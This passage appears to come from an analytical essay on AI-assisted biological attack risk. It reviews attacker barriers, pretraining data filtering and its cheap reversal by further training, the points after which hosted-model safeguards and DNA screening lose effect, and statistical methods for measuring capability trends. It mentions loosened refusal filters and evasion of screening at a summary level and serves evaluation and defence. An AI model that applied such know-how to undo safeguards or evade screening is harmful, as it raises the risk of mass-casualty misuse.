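The third premise is the weakest, because an attacker needs more than knowledge. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan point out that a biological attack also requires materials, specialised equipment and practical know-how. Access to models did not significantly improve completion of the core tasks in the 2025 laboratory trial, which supports their point. Chan and colleagues cite two earlier studies with similar results. OpenAI found at most a mild, non-significant benefit from GPT-4 among 100 participants, and RAND found no significant difference in viability between attack plans made with and without a language model.

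Some of the information is also public. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) notes that if a model finds dangerous information with a search tool, a person could use the same tool without the model. This objection is good for facts that are easy to find but weaker for troubleshooting, where the best models now far outscore expert virologists who have internet access.

The studies that found little or no benefit all used models from 2025 or earlier. According to a later analysis cited by Chan and colleagues, the practical barriers are overstated because current models can accurately guide someone through a demanding virus-recovery procedure. But a novice may not be able to follow that guidance. Laboratory automation is a better reason to expect these barriers to weaken, although an attacker would still need access to a suitable robot. In experiments that Chan and colleagues review,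 an AI model wrote scripts that made a laboratory robot assemble DNA correctly, and another robotic system grew cells about as well as people do by hand.

Causing mass harm also requires intent, and better models don't obviously create more people who have it. Toner assumes that enough such people exist for some to try. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of Aum Shinrikyo, the cult whose 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000. They argue that a similar group with AI help could do far more damage. The case shows that a determined group can lack expertise, but not whether Aum lacked facts that a model could supply or skills that come from practice.

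How much a model's knowledge helps depends on the attacker. Chan and colleagues expect lone attackers to gain information and troubleshooting help but to remain limited by their practical skills. An organised group can combine a model's advice with its own people and equipment. States gain relatively less because they already have experts, but even a small improvement could matter in a large programme.

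A simple calculation shows how these barriers interact. Suppose an attack succeeds only if the attacker overcomes three independent obstacles, with these chances of success:

| | Knowledge | Practical skill | Materials | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before better models | 20% | 10% | 30% | 0.6% |
| After better models | 80% | 10% | 30% | 2.4% |
| After, with screening that halves access to materials | 80% | 10% | 15% | 1.2% |

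Better knowledge quadruples the chance of a successful attack, even though practical skill remains the tighter constraint. Screening halves the chance in either case, but it prevents more harm once knowledge has spread, because it then lowers the chance by 1.2 percentage points instead of 0.3. Real obstacles aren't independent, since a model that supplies knowledge may also help someone acquire materials or operate equipment. Still, the third premise requires only that knowledge be a barrier some capable attackers would otherwise fail to overcome, even if it isn't the largest one.

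### Filtering the training data

Training-data filtering must happen earlier than any other safeguard. To keep a model from learning hazardous material, developers remove it from the training data before pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns from a huge body of text. Filtering is attractive for open-weight models because an attacker can strip out refusals but can't directly extract knowledge the model doesn't have.

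O'Brien and colleagues tested data filtering by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. Their stronger filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents, and a more selective version that added a classifier used less than 1% of the total computing power. The filtered models did much worse on WMDP's biology questions, falling to about chance when the prompt omitted the answer options. Their general abilities did not noticeably decline.

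The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge with further training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much training as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Further training on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge, but it quickly undid one of the other safeguards.

Filtered models could still use hazardous information supplied to them, and did well when given a passage containing the answer. A second safeguard, which disrupts how the model processes harmful text, prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood both further training and supplied passages.

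The models were small, and the tests measured knowledge related to biological threats, not the ability to carry out an attack. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on WMDP's original biology questions. They removed questions that other models could guess from the answer choices alone, which makes their results more credible than plain WMDP scores.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) suggests that filtering works better as models grow. It used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in and removed individual words or parts of words from the training data instead of whole documents. The largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents reduced performance only to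 that of an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing power.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found the same trend when they left viral proteins out of the training data. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. But one family of viruses accounted for about 78% of the largest filtered model's loss in predicting viral sequences, so the average overstates the effect on other families.

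Undoing the filter to restore the largest protein model's performance cost at most about $80 in computing. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 for an attacker who already had suitable data and the skill to use it. Data could be the larger obstacle, because experts would have to collect and check it. That obstacle shrinks when the excluded material is already public or someone publishes a good collection. In this way, a growing stock of hazardous knowledge can weaken a safeguard even if the best model does not improve.

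A newer method makes recovery harder by also pushing a model away from unwanted knowledge during pretraining. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models at regular intervals to predict medical text less accurately while they learned everything else. Their largest model, with about one billion parameters, then needed 20 times as much medical text to recover as a model trained with filtering alone. The smallest needed only three times as much, so this method also seems to improve with model size.

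The increase is small in absolute terms, from 0.1 million to 2.1 million tokens, or about 0.01% of the amount used in pretraining. After longer retraining, the model did no worse on medical tasks than one with token filtering. Nobody has yet shown that *DETER* works on a model large enough to be dangerous.

Filtering can therefore delay attackers with little money or skill, but it can't secure an open-weight model by itself. It also has to happen before any unfiltered open-weight model has the same knowledge, since an attacker could use that model instead.

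### When other measures stop working

Premise 4 is true of only some measures. The table shows the last point at which each measure can take effect and how accumulating hazardous knowledge changes that window.

| Measure | Last chance to apply it | Effect of accumulation on the window |
|---|---|---|
| Training-data filtering | Before pretraining | Closes for knowledge that an unfiltered open-weight model already has; stays open for new knowledge |
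| Refusals in an open-weight model | Before release | Closes at release, whether or not knowledge accumulates |
| Refusals in a hosted model | While the developer controls the model | Ends earlier if open-weight models and tools catch up sooner |
| Classifiers around a hosted model | While the developer controls the model | Ends earlier, for the same reason |
| Access checks on a hosted model's users | Before an unsuitable user gets access | Ends earlier, for the same reason |
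| DNA-synthesis screening | Before an attacker obtains the DNA | Not closed by a model's release, but new equipment and designs can weaken screening |
| Detection and medical countermeasures | Before an outbreak causes most of its harm | Unaffected, but a higher risk is a reason to start sooner |

Safeguards on a hosted model lose most of their value for an ability once an open-weight model has the same ability, and a growing stock of tools can bring that date forward. The safeguards remain useful for abilities that no open-weight model has, so each advance at the frontier opens a new window for intervention.

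DNA-synthesis screening happens when a digital design is about to become a physical molecule, which is why Righetti and colleagues expect it to last longer than refusals or data filtering. But it can still weaken. Chan and colleagues note that benchtop machines are making synthesis more widely available, and that AI can design hazardous sequences unlike the known ones that screening systems look for. Leading models already do well on SecureBio's test of evading such screening. Screeners can use AI to recognise new designs, but a programme that never updates its methods will become less effective.

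Access to new pathogen data could also be controlled, but only until the data are published. Righetti and colleagues estimate that AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts protein structures, cost about $1 million to train at 2021 prices and could cost as little as $50,000 on 2026 hardware. The protein data used to train it cost about $12 billion to collect. If other dangerous abilities also depend on expensive data, restricting a few new datasets could achieve more than restricting computing power. Righetti and colleagues accept that some harmful abilities may need little new data.

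Detection and medical countermeasures can reduce harm even after an attack begins. Toner's suggestions include broad-spectrum antivirals, stocks of protective equipment and better disease monitoring. Work on all of these can start before anyone knows which model or pathogen an attacker will use. Hendrycks and colleagues object that treatments for engineered pathogens take time to develop while the disease spreads. That delay is a good reason not to rely on treatments developed only after an outbreak, but it is also a reason to prepare general-purpose defences in advance.

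### Does intervention have to come earlier?

The conclusion that intervention must come earlier can mean two things. One is that safeguards that depend on a model's training must come before its release, which is true of every open-weight model even if no knowledge accumulates. The other, stronger claim is that there is less and less time to intervene before an ability spreads. This requires either that open-weight models catch up faster or that the knowledge accumulating around existing models makes them more dangerous before better ones arrive. The lag estimates don't establish that open-weight models are catching up faster, and the evidence that accumulating knowledge makes existing models more dangerous is better in cyber security than in biology.

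Several recent statements are more urgent. Toner thought the window for known pathogens had already opened. Kapoor and Narayanan say that publicly available capabilities are at most a few months behind the frontier, because open-weight models and hosted services spread them quickly. Righetti and colleagues write that biosecurity measures that assume "coding is hard" may have "a limited shelf life". They cite the Evo 2 experiment, rapid progress in coding agents, and growth of two to four times a year in the computing power used to train leading biological models.

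This evidence supports preparing now, but it doesn't show that the window for preventing biological attacks is about to close. The Evo 2 experiment changed a model's predictions but didn't change what anyone could make in a laboratory. According to Chan and colleagues, no published study has shown AI designing a new human pathogen that researchers then built and validated.

### Restricting access or preparing for its spread

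Hendrycks and colleagues favour nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous abilities away from terrorists and other rogue actors. They would let technology spread widely if it mainly helps defenders, but restrict it if it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe. They would restrict AI for bioweapons because a pathogen can spread before anyone develops a cure, and AI for attacks on critical infrastructure because operators can leave known software flaws unfixed for years. They don't expect to stop the most capable states from stealing models, so evidence that states can catch up does little to refute their plan.

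Kapoor and Narayanan reject long-term nonproliferation as intrusive and fragile. They argue that governments would have to restrict open-weight models and even access to hosted ones to enforce it, and that a single breakthrough that made training cheaper could undo the effort. They prefer resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. In their earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that a model often lacks the context to identify a harmful request because the request is only one piece of a larger plan. They would therefore put the main defences against biological misuse at the points where attackers buy materials and suppliers screen orders.

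They support their case with the history of computer security. Automated tools have long found software flaws at a scale no person could match, and open access helped defenders fix those flaws. The United States restricted encryption, then lifted most of the restrictions, and encryption went on to protect online banking and commerce. These are good precedents for software that defenders can update quickly, but weaker ones for biology, where a new vaccine or treatment takes much longer than a software update. Hendrycks and colleagues' rule would have favoured the spread of encryption, so the disagreement is about which technologies favour attackers.

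*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to combine the two approaches. It traces harm from the development and spread of an ability, through its use and the first harmful event, to the wider damage. Controls on models act on development and spread. Adaptation acts later, by making harmful use harder, preventing it from succeeding, or limiting the damage. In biology, that could mean screening DNA orders, protecting people from infection, and treating those who fall ill.

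Like Toner, Bernardi and colleagues expect controls on a fixed level of ability to become less practical. They cite an estimate that 29 organisations had already trained 56 models using more computing power than was used to train GPT-3. But neither they nor Toner would abandon controls altogether. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that limiting access to advanced systems might help in the short run.

For biology, the strongest case is for delaying open access to new dangerous abilities while governments and companies build defences that don't depend on the model. A delay of a few months is worth little if nobody uses it to build them, and work on the slower defences must start before the delay begins. Kapoor and Narayanan blame weak government capacity for the lack of investment so far. That is a serious problem for their own plan, because resilience requires many agencies and companies to act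 together. Toner's list of biological defences gives no timelines, so readers can't tell from it which would be ready before an open-weight model catches up.

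## What evidence would support a claim of change over time

"AI is getting more dangerous" can mean several things, some of which need much more evidence than others. The table lists five versions, from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Least evidence needed | A finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability rose | An old and a new model take the same private questions with the same tools, budget and scoring, and without safeguards. The gain is larger than its margin of error. | The old model does as well once testers give it the new tools. |
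| Accessible assistance rose | Testers send the same requests to the public service on two recorded dates, and experts judge that users get more useful hazardous help on the later date. | Users get no more useful help, even if the model scores higher without its safeguards. |
| Human uplift rose | Two randomised trials use the same task, kind of participant and comparison group, and the model makes a clearly larger difference in the later one. | The groups with and without a model improve equally. |
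| Real-world risk rose | Uplift has grown, people who intend harm can get the materials they need, and defences have not improved enough to compensate. | Better defences prevent more harm than the added help makes possible. |
| The window shortened | For several comparable capabilities, dated records show less time between the first warning and uncontrolled access in later cases. | The later intervals are as long as the earlier ones. |

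The claim that accessible assistance has increased can be true even when the weaker claim, that capability has increased, is false. Loosening a filter, as xAI apparently did with Grok 4.7, makes more assistance accessible without making the model more capable.

Attacks that cause mass harm are so rare that counting them measures the risk poorly. If ten years pass without one, the 95% upper limit on the underlying rate is still about three per decade, so the count could not reveal a rise from one attack per century to two. For biology, researchers must therefore estimate the risk from evidence about each obstacle an attacker faces. Cyber attacks are common enough to count, but the count also rises when defenders get better at noticing them.

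The claim about the window has a similar problem, because there are few cases to compare. Suppose three older capabilities took 6, 9 and 12 months to go from first warning to uncontrolled access, and three newer ones took 4, 7 and 10. The average fell by two months, but the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from almost nine months shorter to almost five months longer.

Researchers must also include capabilities that no open-weight model has matched yet. A capability that testers first demonstrated six months ago can't have a completed interval longer than six months. If they count only completed intervals, recent windows will look short even when nothing has changed.

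The closing date depends on the task as well as the attacker. Commey notes that a model may be an adequate substitute for finding software flaws but not for carrying out a whole intrusion, so researchers must define each capability precisely before dating it.

### Why a comparison on one date cannot show a trend

Comparing several companies' current products shows how they differ, but not how any of them has changed. *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (Richter, 2026) compared four products this way. The main test had 73 harmless science prompts in a novice's words. Richter gave all of them to ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, but only 21 to Meta's Muse Spark. Richter scored each reply by counting numerical details such as times, temperatures and volumes. Among the three fully tested products, Gemini scored highest on 78% of the prompts.

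After a further set of prompts with hints of harmful intent, Richter concluded that Gemini's capability seemed to be outpacing its moderation. "Outpacing" is a claim about two rates of change, but the study tested only one version of each product. Gemini could have had the same imbalance a year earlier, or a worse one that Google was correcting. Testing the claim would require running the same prompts on earlier and later versions of Gemini.

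The scoring makes even the comparison between products uncertain. It counted a repeated number each time it appeared and a range as two details, so longer answers tended to score higher. Muse Spark's replies averaged 5,000 characters, Gemini's 3,400, ChatGPT's 2,000 and Claude's 1,700. Richter treated a reply without numbers as overly cautious, but the prompts deliberately didn't ask for numbers, and ChatGPT put many of its details in images. But Richter published links to the conversations, which gives later researchers a dated baseline.

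Refusal rates differ so much between products that changing which ones a survey includes can look like a trend. Weidener and colleagues sent identical biology prompts to 19 models in May 2026 and recorded refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. Wintermute and colleagues found that refusals of legitimate tasks ranged from 7% to 74%. If a survey covers one product that refuses 90% of requests and another that refuses 10%, the average is 50%. If next year's survey adds a third product that also refuses 10%, the average falls to 37%, although neither of the original products has changed.

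Testing old and new releases of the same product on the same day can show how capability changed between releases. Showing what help users got in the past requires records from the time, because the developer may have changed the old model's filters since then.

### How uncertain a three-point gain is

On the Virology Capabilities Test, SecureBio scored GPT-6.2 Astra at about 61%, roughly three points above GPT-6 Astra. The test's 322 questions are a sample of all the virology questions that its designers could have written, so another sample would have given somewhat different scores. For a score p on n questions, the standard error is

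√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.61 × 0.39 / 322) = 0.027

or 2.7 percentage points. The older model's score has about the same error. If the two errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be √2 × 2.7, or about 3.8 points. The 95% confidence interval for a three-point gain would then run from a fall of about four points to a rise of about ten, so the gain proves little.

SecureBio ran each question at least ten times, which averages out much of the luck in individual answers, so the true error is somewhat smaller than the formula gives. The gain over GPT-6 Astra also depends on the variant of GPT-6.2 Astra. Four variants from the same checkpoint scored between about 59% and 62%, so the gain could be from one to four points.

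The errors aren't independent in practice, because both models answered the same questions. If a set happens to be easy, both scores rise, and the difference between them hardly changes. Testers can use this by comparing the models question by question. They ignore the questions that both models got right or both got wrong, and count only those on which the models differed. Let b be the number that only the new model got right and c the number that only the old one did. The gain is (b − c) / n, and its standard error is

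√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

Three invented results for 322 questions show how much this can help. In each, the new model gets ten more questions right, but the number of disagreements differs.

| Only the new model right | Only the old model right | Gain (points) | Standard error (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 70 | 3.1 | 3.8 | −4.3 to 10.6 |
| 25 | 15 | 3.1 | 2.0 | −0.7 to 6.9 |
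| 15 | 5 | 3.1 | 1.4 | 0.4 to 5.8 |

In the top row, the two models' answers are almost unrelated, so the comparison is no more precise than one between independent scores. Models from the same family probably agree much more often. The gain is just distinguishable from zero with 20 disagreements, but not with 40. At the disagreement rate in the middle row, testers would need about 1,000 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a gain of this size.

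To do this calculation, readers need to know which questions each model got right, not just the two overall scores. Testers can publish these results by question number without revealing the text of the questions. If many questions are near-duplicates, the formula understates the error, because ten versions of one question provide little more information than one.

Large changes are easier to establish. SecureBio found that Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of BioTIER's benign prompts in one run and 56.7% in a later one. Even if the two runs had used different sets of 144 prompts, the standard error of the change would be about 5.8 points, less than a third of the rise. Grok 4.7's refusals of hazardous prompts fell by about 8.5 points, with a standard error of about 2.6 by the same cautious method. Public evidence that these safeguards changed is therefore much stronger than evidence that GPT-6.2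 Astra knows more virology than GPT-6 Astra.

Testers also have to avoid picking the most striking result after they see the scores. GPT-6.2 Astra scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on three of five knowledge tests and lower on the other two. If nothing had changed and each test had a 2.5% chance of showing a significant gain by luck, the chance of at least one false gain across five independent tests would be about 12%. Testers can reduce this risk by naming their main test in advance or by setting a stricter standard for each test.

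### Fitting a trend through several models

When researchers fit a trend, each model is one observation, however many questions it answered. If they estimate a doubling time from eight models, they have eight observations, and a thousand extra questions would make each observation more precise but wouldn't give them more observations.

A series of model releases may provide fewer independent data points than the number of releases suggests. Successive releases from one company often share training data and methods, so an improvement in one is likely to appear in the next. Variants of a single checkpoint are even more closely related. SecureBio's chart of virology scores over time has four points for GPT-6.2 Astra, which helps readers compare its variants, but a trend fitted to that chart should count the four as one model.

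A few recent data points can halve an estimated doubling time. Suppose a company releases a model every four months, and the time horizons of the first six double exactly every eight months. The next two models have horizons 2.4 times as long as the trend predicts.

| Models included in the fit | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| First six | 8.0 months |
| All eight | 5.9 months |
| Last four | 4.0 months |
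| Last four, without the newest | 3.6 months |
| Last four, without the second newest | 4.2 months |

Researchers often check a trend by leaving out one model at a time. Here that check would be falsely reassuring, because the result stays close to four months whichever of the two new models they remove. Removing both brings it back to eight months. If the two models share a breakthrough, they are one piece of evidence for faster growth, not two. A better check is to leave out one model family or developer at a time.

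The example also shows how much the estimated trend depends on the start date of the fit. That date needs a reason other than the scores, such as the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024, which is the reason for the start date in AISI's revised cyber trend. If researchers instead pick the date that makes recent growth steepest, they will often mistake random variation for a break in the trend.

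They can guard against this by fixing a rule before new models come out. For example, they could publish the current trend with an 80% prediction interval, the range expected to contain four out of five new results. They would announce a faster trend only if the next three models, from at least two developers, all scored above that range. If the trend had not changed, each model would have a 10% chance of scoring that high, so if the results were independent, the rule would give a false alarm about once in 1,000 times. The real rate would be higher, because an error in the fitted line affects all three models. The rule also delays the announcement until three models are out, which is a reason to use it for claims about trends and not for decisions about safeguards.

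When a model reaches the top of a test, its result is only a minimum for its time horizon. Leaving the model out, or recording that minimum as its actual time horizon, would make progress look too slow. Statistical methods for incomplete measurements can use the minimum while allowing that the true value may be higher.

### A study that could detect change

Most of the necessary methods already exist, but someone has to combine them and keep them going for years. A usable study could follow these steps:

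1. Before testing, the researchers choose one of the five claims and write down their main test, the smallest change that would matter and how they will analyse the results. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* also asks evaluators to state the context of use, such as whether a test represents a typical user, a specialist or someone with malicious intent.
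2. They write private questions and keep some of them in every round as anchors. They also check for shortcuts. Chan and colleagues warn that a model can solve some tests on biological sequences from simple features such as sequence length, so testers should confirm that its performance holds up when those features can't help.
3. They test each model in a frozen condition, with the same prompts, tools and budget as in earlier rounds, and in a best-effort condition with the best methods available.
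4. On the same day, they rerun several older models in both conditions. The Frontier Model Forum recommends comparing models at similar stages of development, so an unfinished checkpoint shouldn't stand in for a finished model.
5. They test with safeguards on and off, and record whether the model refused or a filter blocked each unanswered request.
6. At longer intervals, because of the cost, they repeat a human trial with the same tasks, comparison group and kind of participant.
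7. Between rounds, they keep dated records of who can use each capability and which protective measures are in place.
8. An organisation independent of the developers publishes the results, including those that show no change.

Testing an old and a new model under frozen and best-effort conditions, each with safeguards on and off, gives eight combinations. Asking each of 322 questions ten times per combination produces 25,760 answers, which a computer can collect and mark. The human trials and the dated records will take most of the effort.

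NIST, the US standards agency, has launched a programme that could serve as a precedent for keeping test questions private. It tests models on unseen data in an isolated environment, so that developers can't train on the questions (NIST, 2026). Participation is voluntary, and the programme covers AI performance in general. A version for hazardous capabilities would need stricter security.

Companies retire hosted models, but they could promise to archive each major release for approved testers, along with the version without safeguards and a record of the settings. The settings matter because a model can behave differently if the developer changes its hidden instructions or reasoning budget.

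Testers can save a copy of an open-weight model and run it unchanged for years. If the copy's score in the frozen condition rises by more than chance would explain, something in the test must have changed. Testers can't do this check with a hosted model, because its developer may have altered the service.

The version without safeguards should meet the same clear standard in every round. According to Bowen and colleagues, it should comply with every request it is able to fulfil. Results with safeguards on show only the minimum harm an attacker could cause, because new ways around the safeguards keep appearing. A study should therefore retest old safeguards with new attack methods, just as it repeats its capability tests with new tools.

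The study's dated records should include each change to a filter as well as each release. Commey recommends estimating how long each group would take to find a substitute, how much a release would add to what that group can do, and how quickly and widely defenders can deploy protection. Researchers should measure how far safeguards deter misuse separately from how much they hinder legitimate work.

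### Reporting standards and the cost of disclosure

Several groups have begun to standardise how evaluators report their work. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* describes the launch of a network of independent evaluation organisations. SecureBio reviewed its assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra against the forum's AEF-1 standard for transparent independent assessments. It also follows its own principles, which expand on AEF-1, in every assessment. OpenAI suggested ways to bring out Astra's full capabilities, but SecureBio kept control of its methods.

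Governments are also working on common methods. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives guidance on automated tests of language models. The network's ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Shared methods would make it easier for one institute to repeat another's test. But a standard for individual reports isn't enough to produce a series of comparable results, because someone also has to preserve the questions, the code and the old models.

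Full disclosure would make results easier to check, but it would also expose hazardous material and make the questions unusable in later rounds. According to AISI's summary, the Canadian institute's approach is to be as open as possible about aims and methods while withholding sensitive datasets and details of successful attacks on safeguards. That is a good default for a long series of evaluations. However, AISI also reports that evaluators who discussed the issue did not settle exactly what to share.

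A study could publish its analysis code, the number of questions, the refusals, the settings and the right-or-wrong result for each numbered question. It could also publish a cryptographic hash of the question file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Outsiders could then check that the anchor questions had stayed the same without seeing them. The question labels should not reveal each question's subject, because the results could then help an attacker choose a model.

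An archive also creates a security risk, because each unprotected old model is another target for thieves, and the collection becomes more dangerous as developers add newer models. Developers could avoid sending copies elsewhere by keeping the models on their own systems and letting evaluators work there. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) lists possible terms for such work, including confidentiality agreements, limits on copies outside the company and rules for storing or deleting evaluators' notes.

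Those terms can also weaken a study. A company that controls the notes can make an unwelcome result hard to confirm, and if it deletes them after each assessment, nobody can compare one assessment with the next. Holding the notes in escrow with a third party would protect the company's secrets and preserve the records needed for comparison. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* also suggests rotating evaluators so that they don't grow too close to the company. New evaluators may run or grade a test differently, so they should first regrade a sample of old answers.
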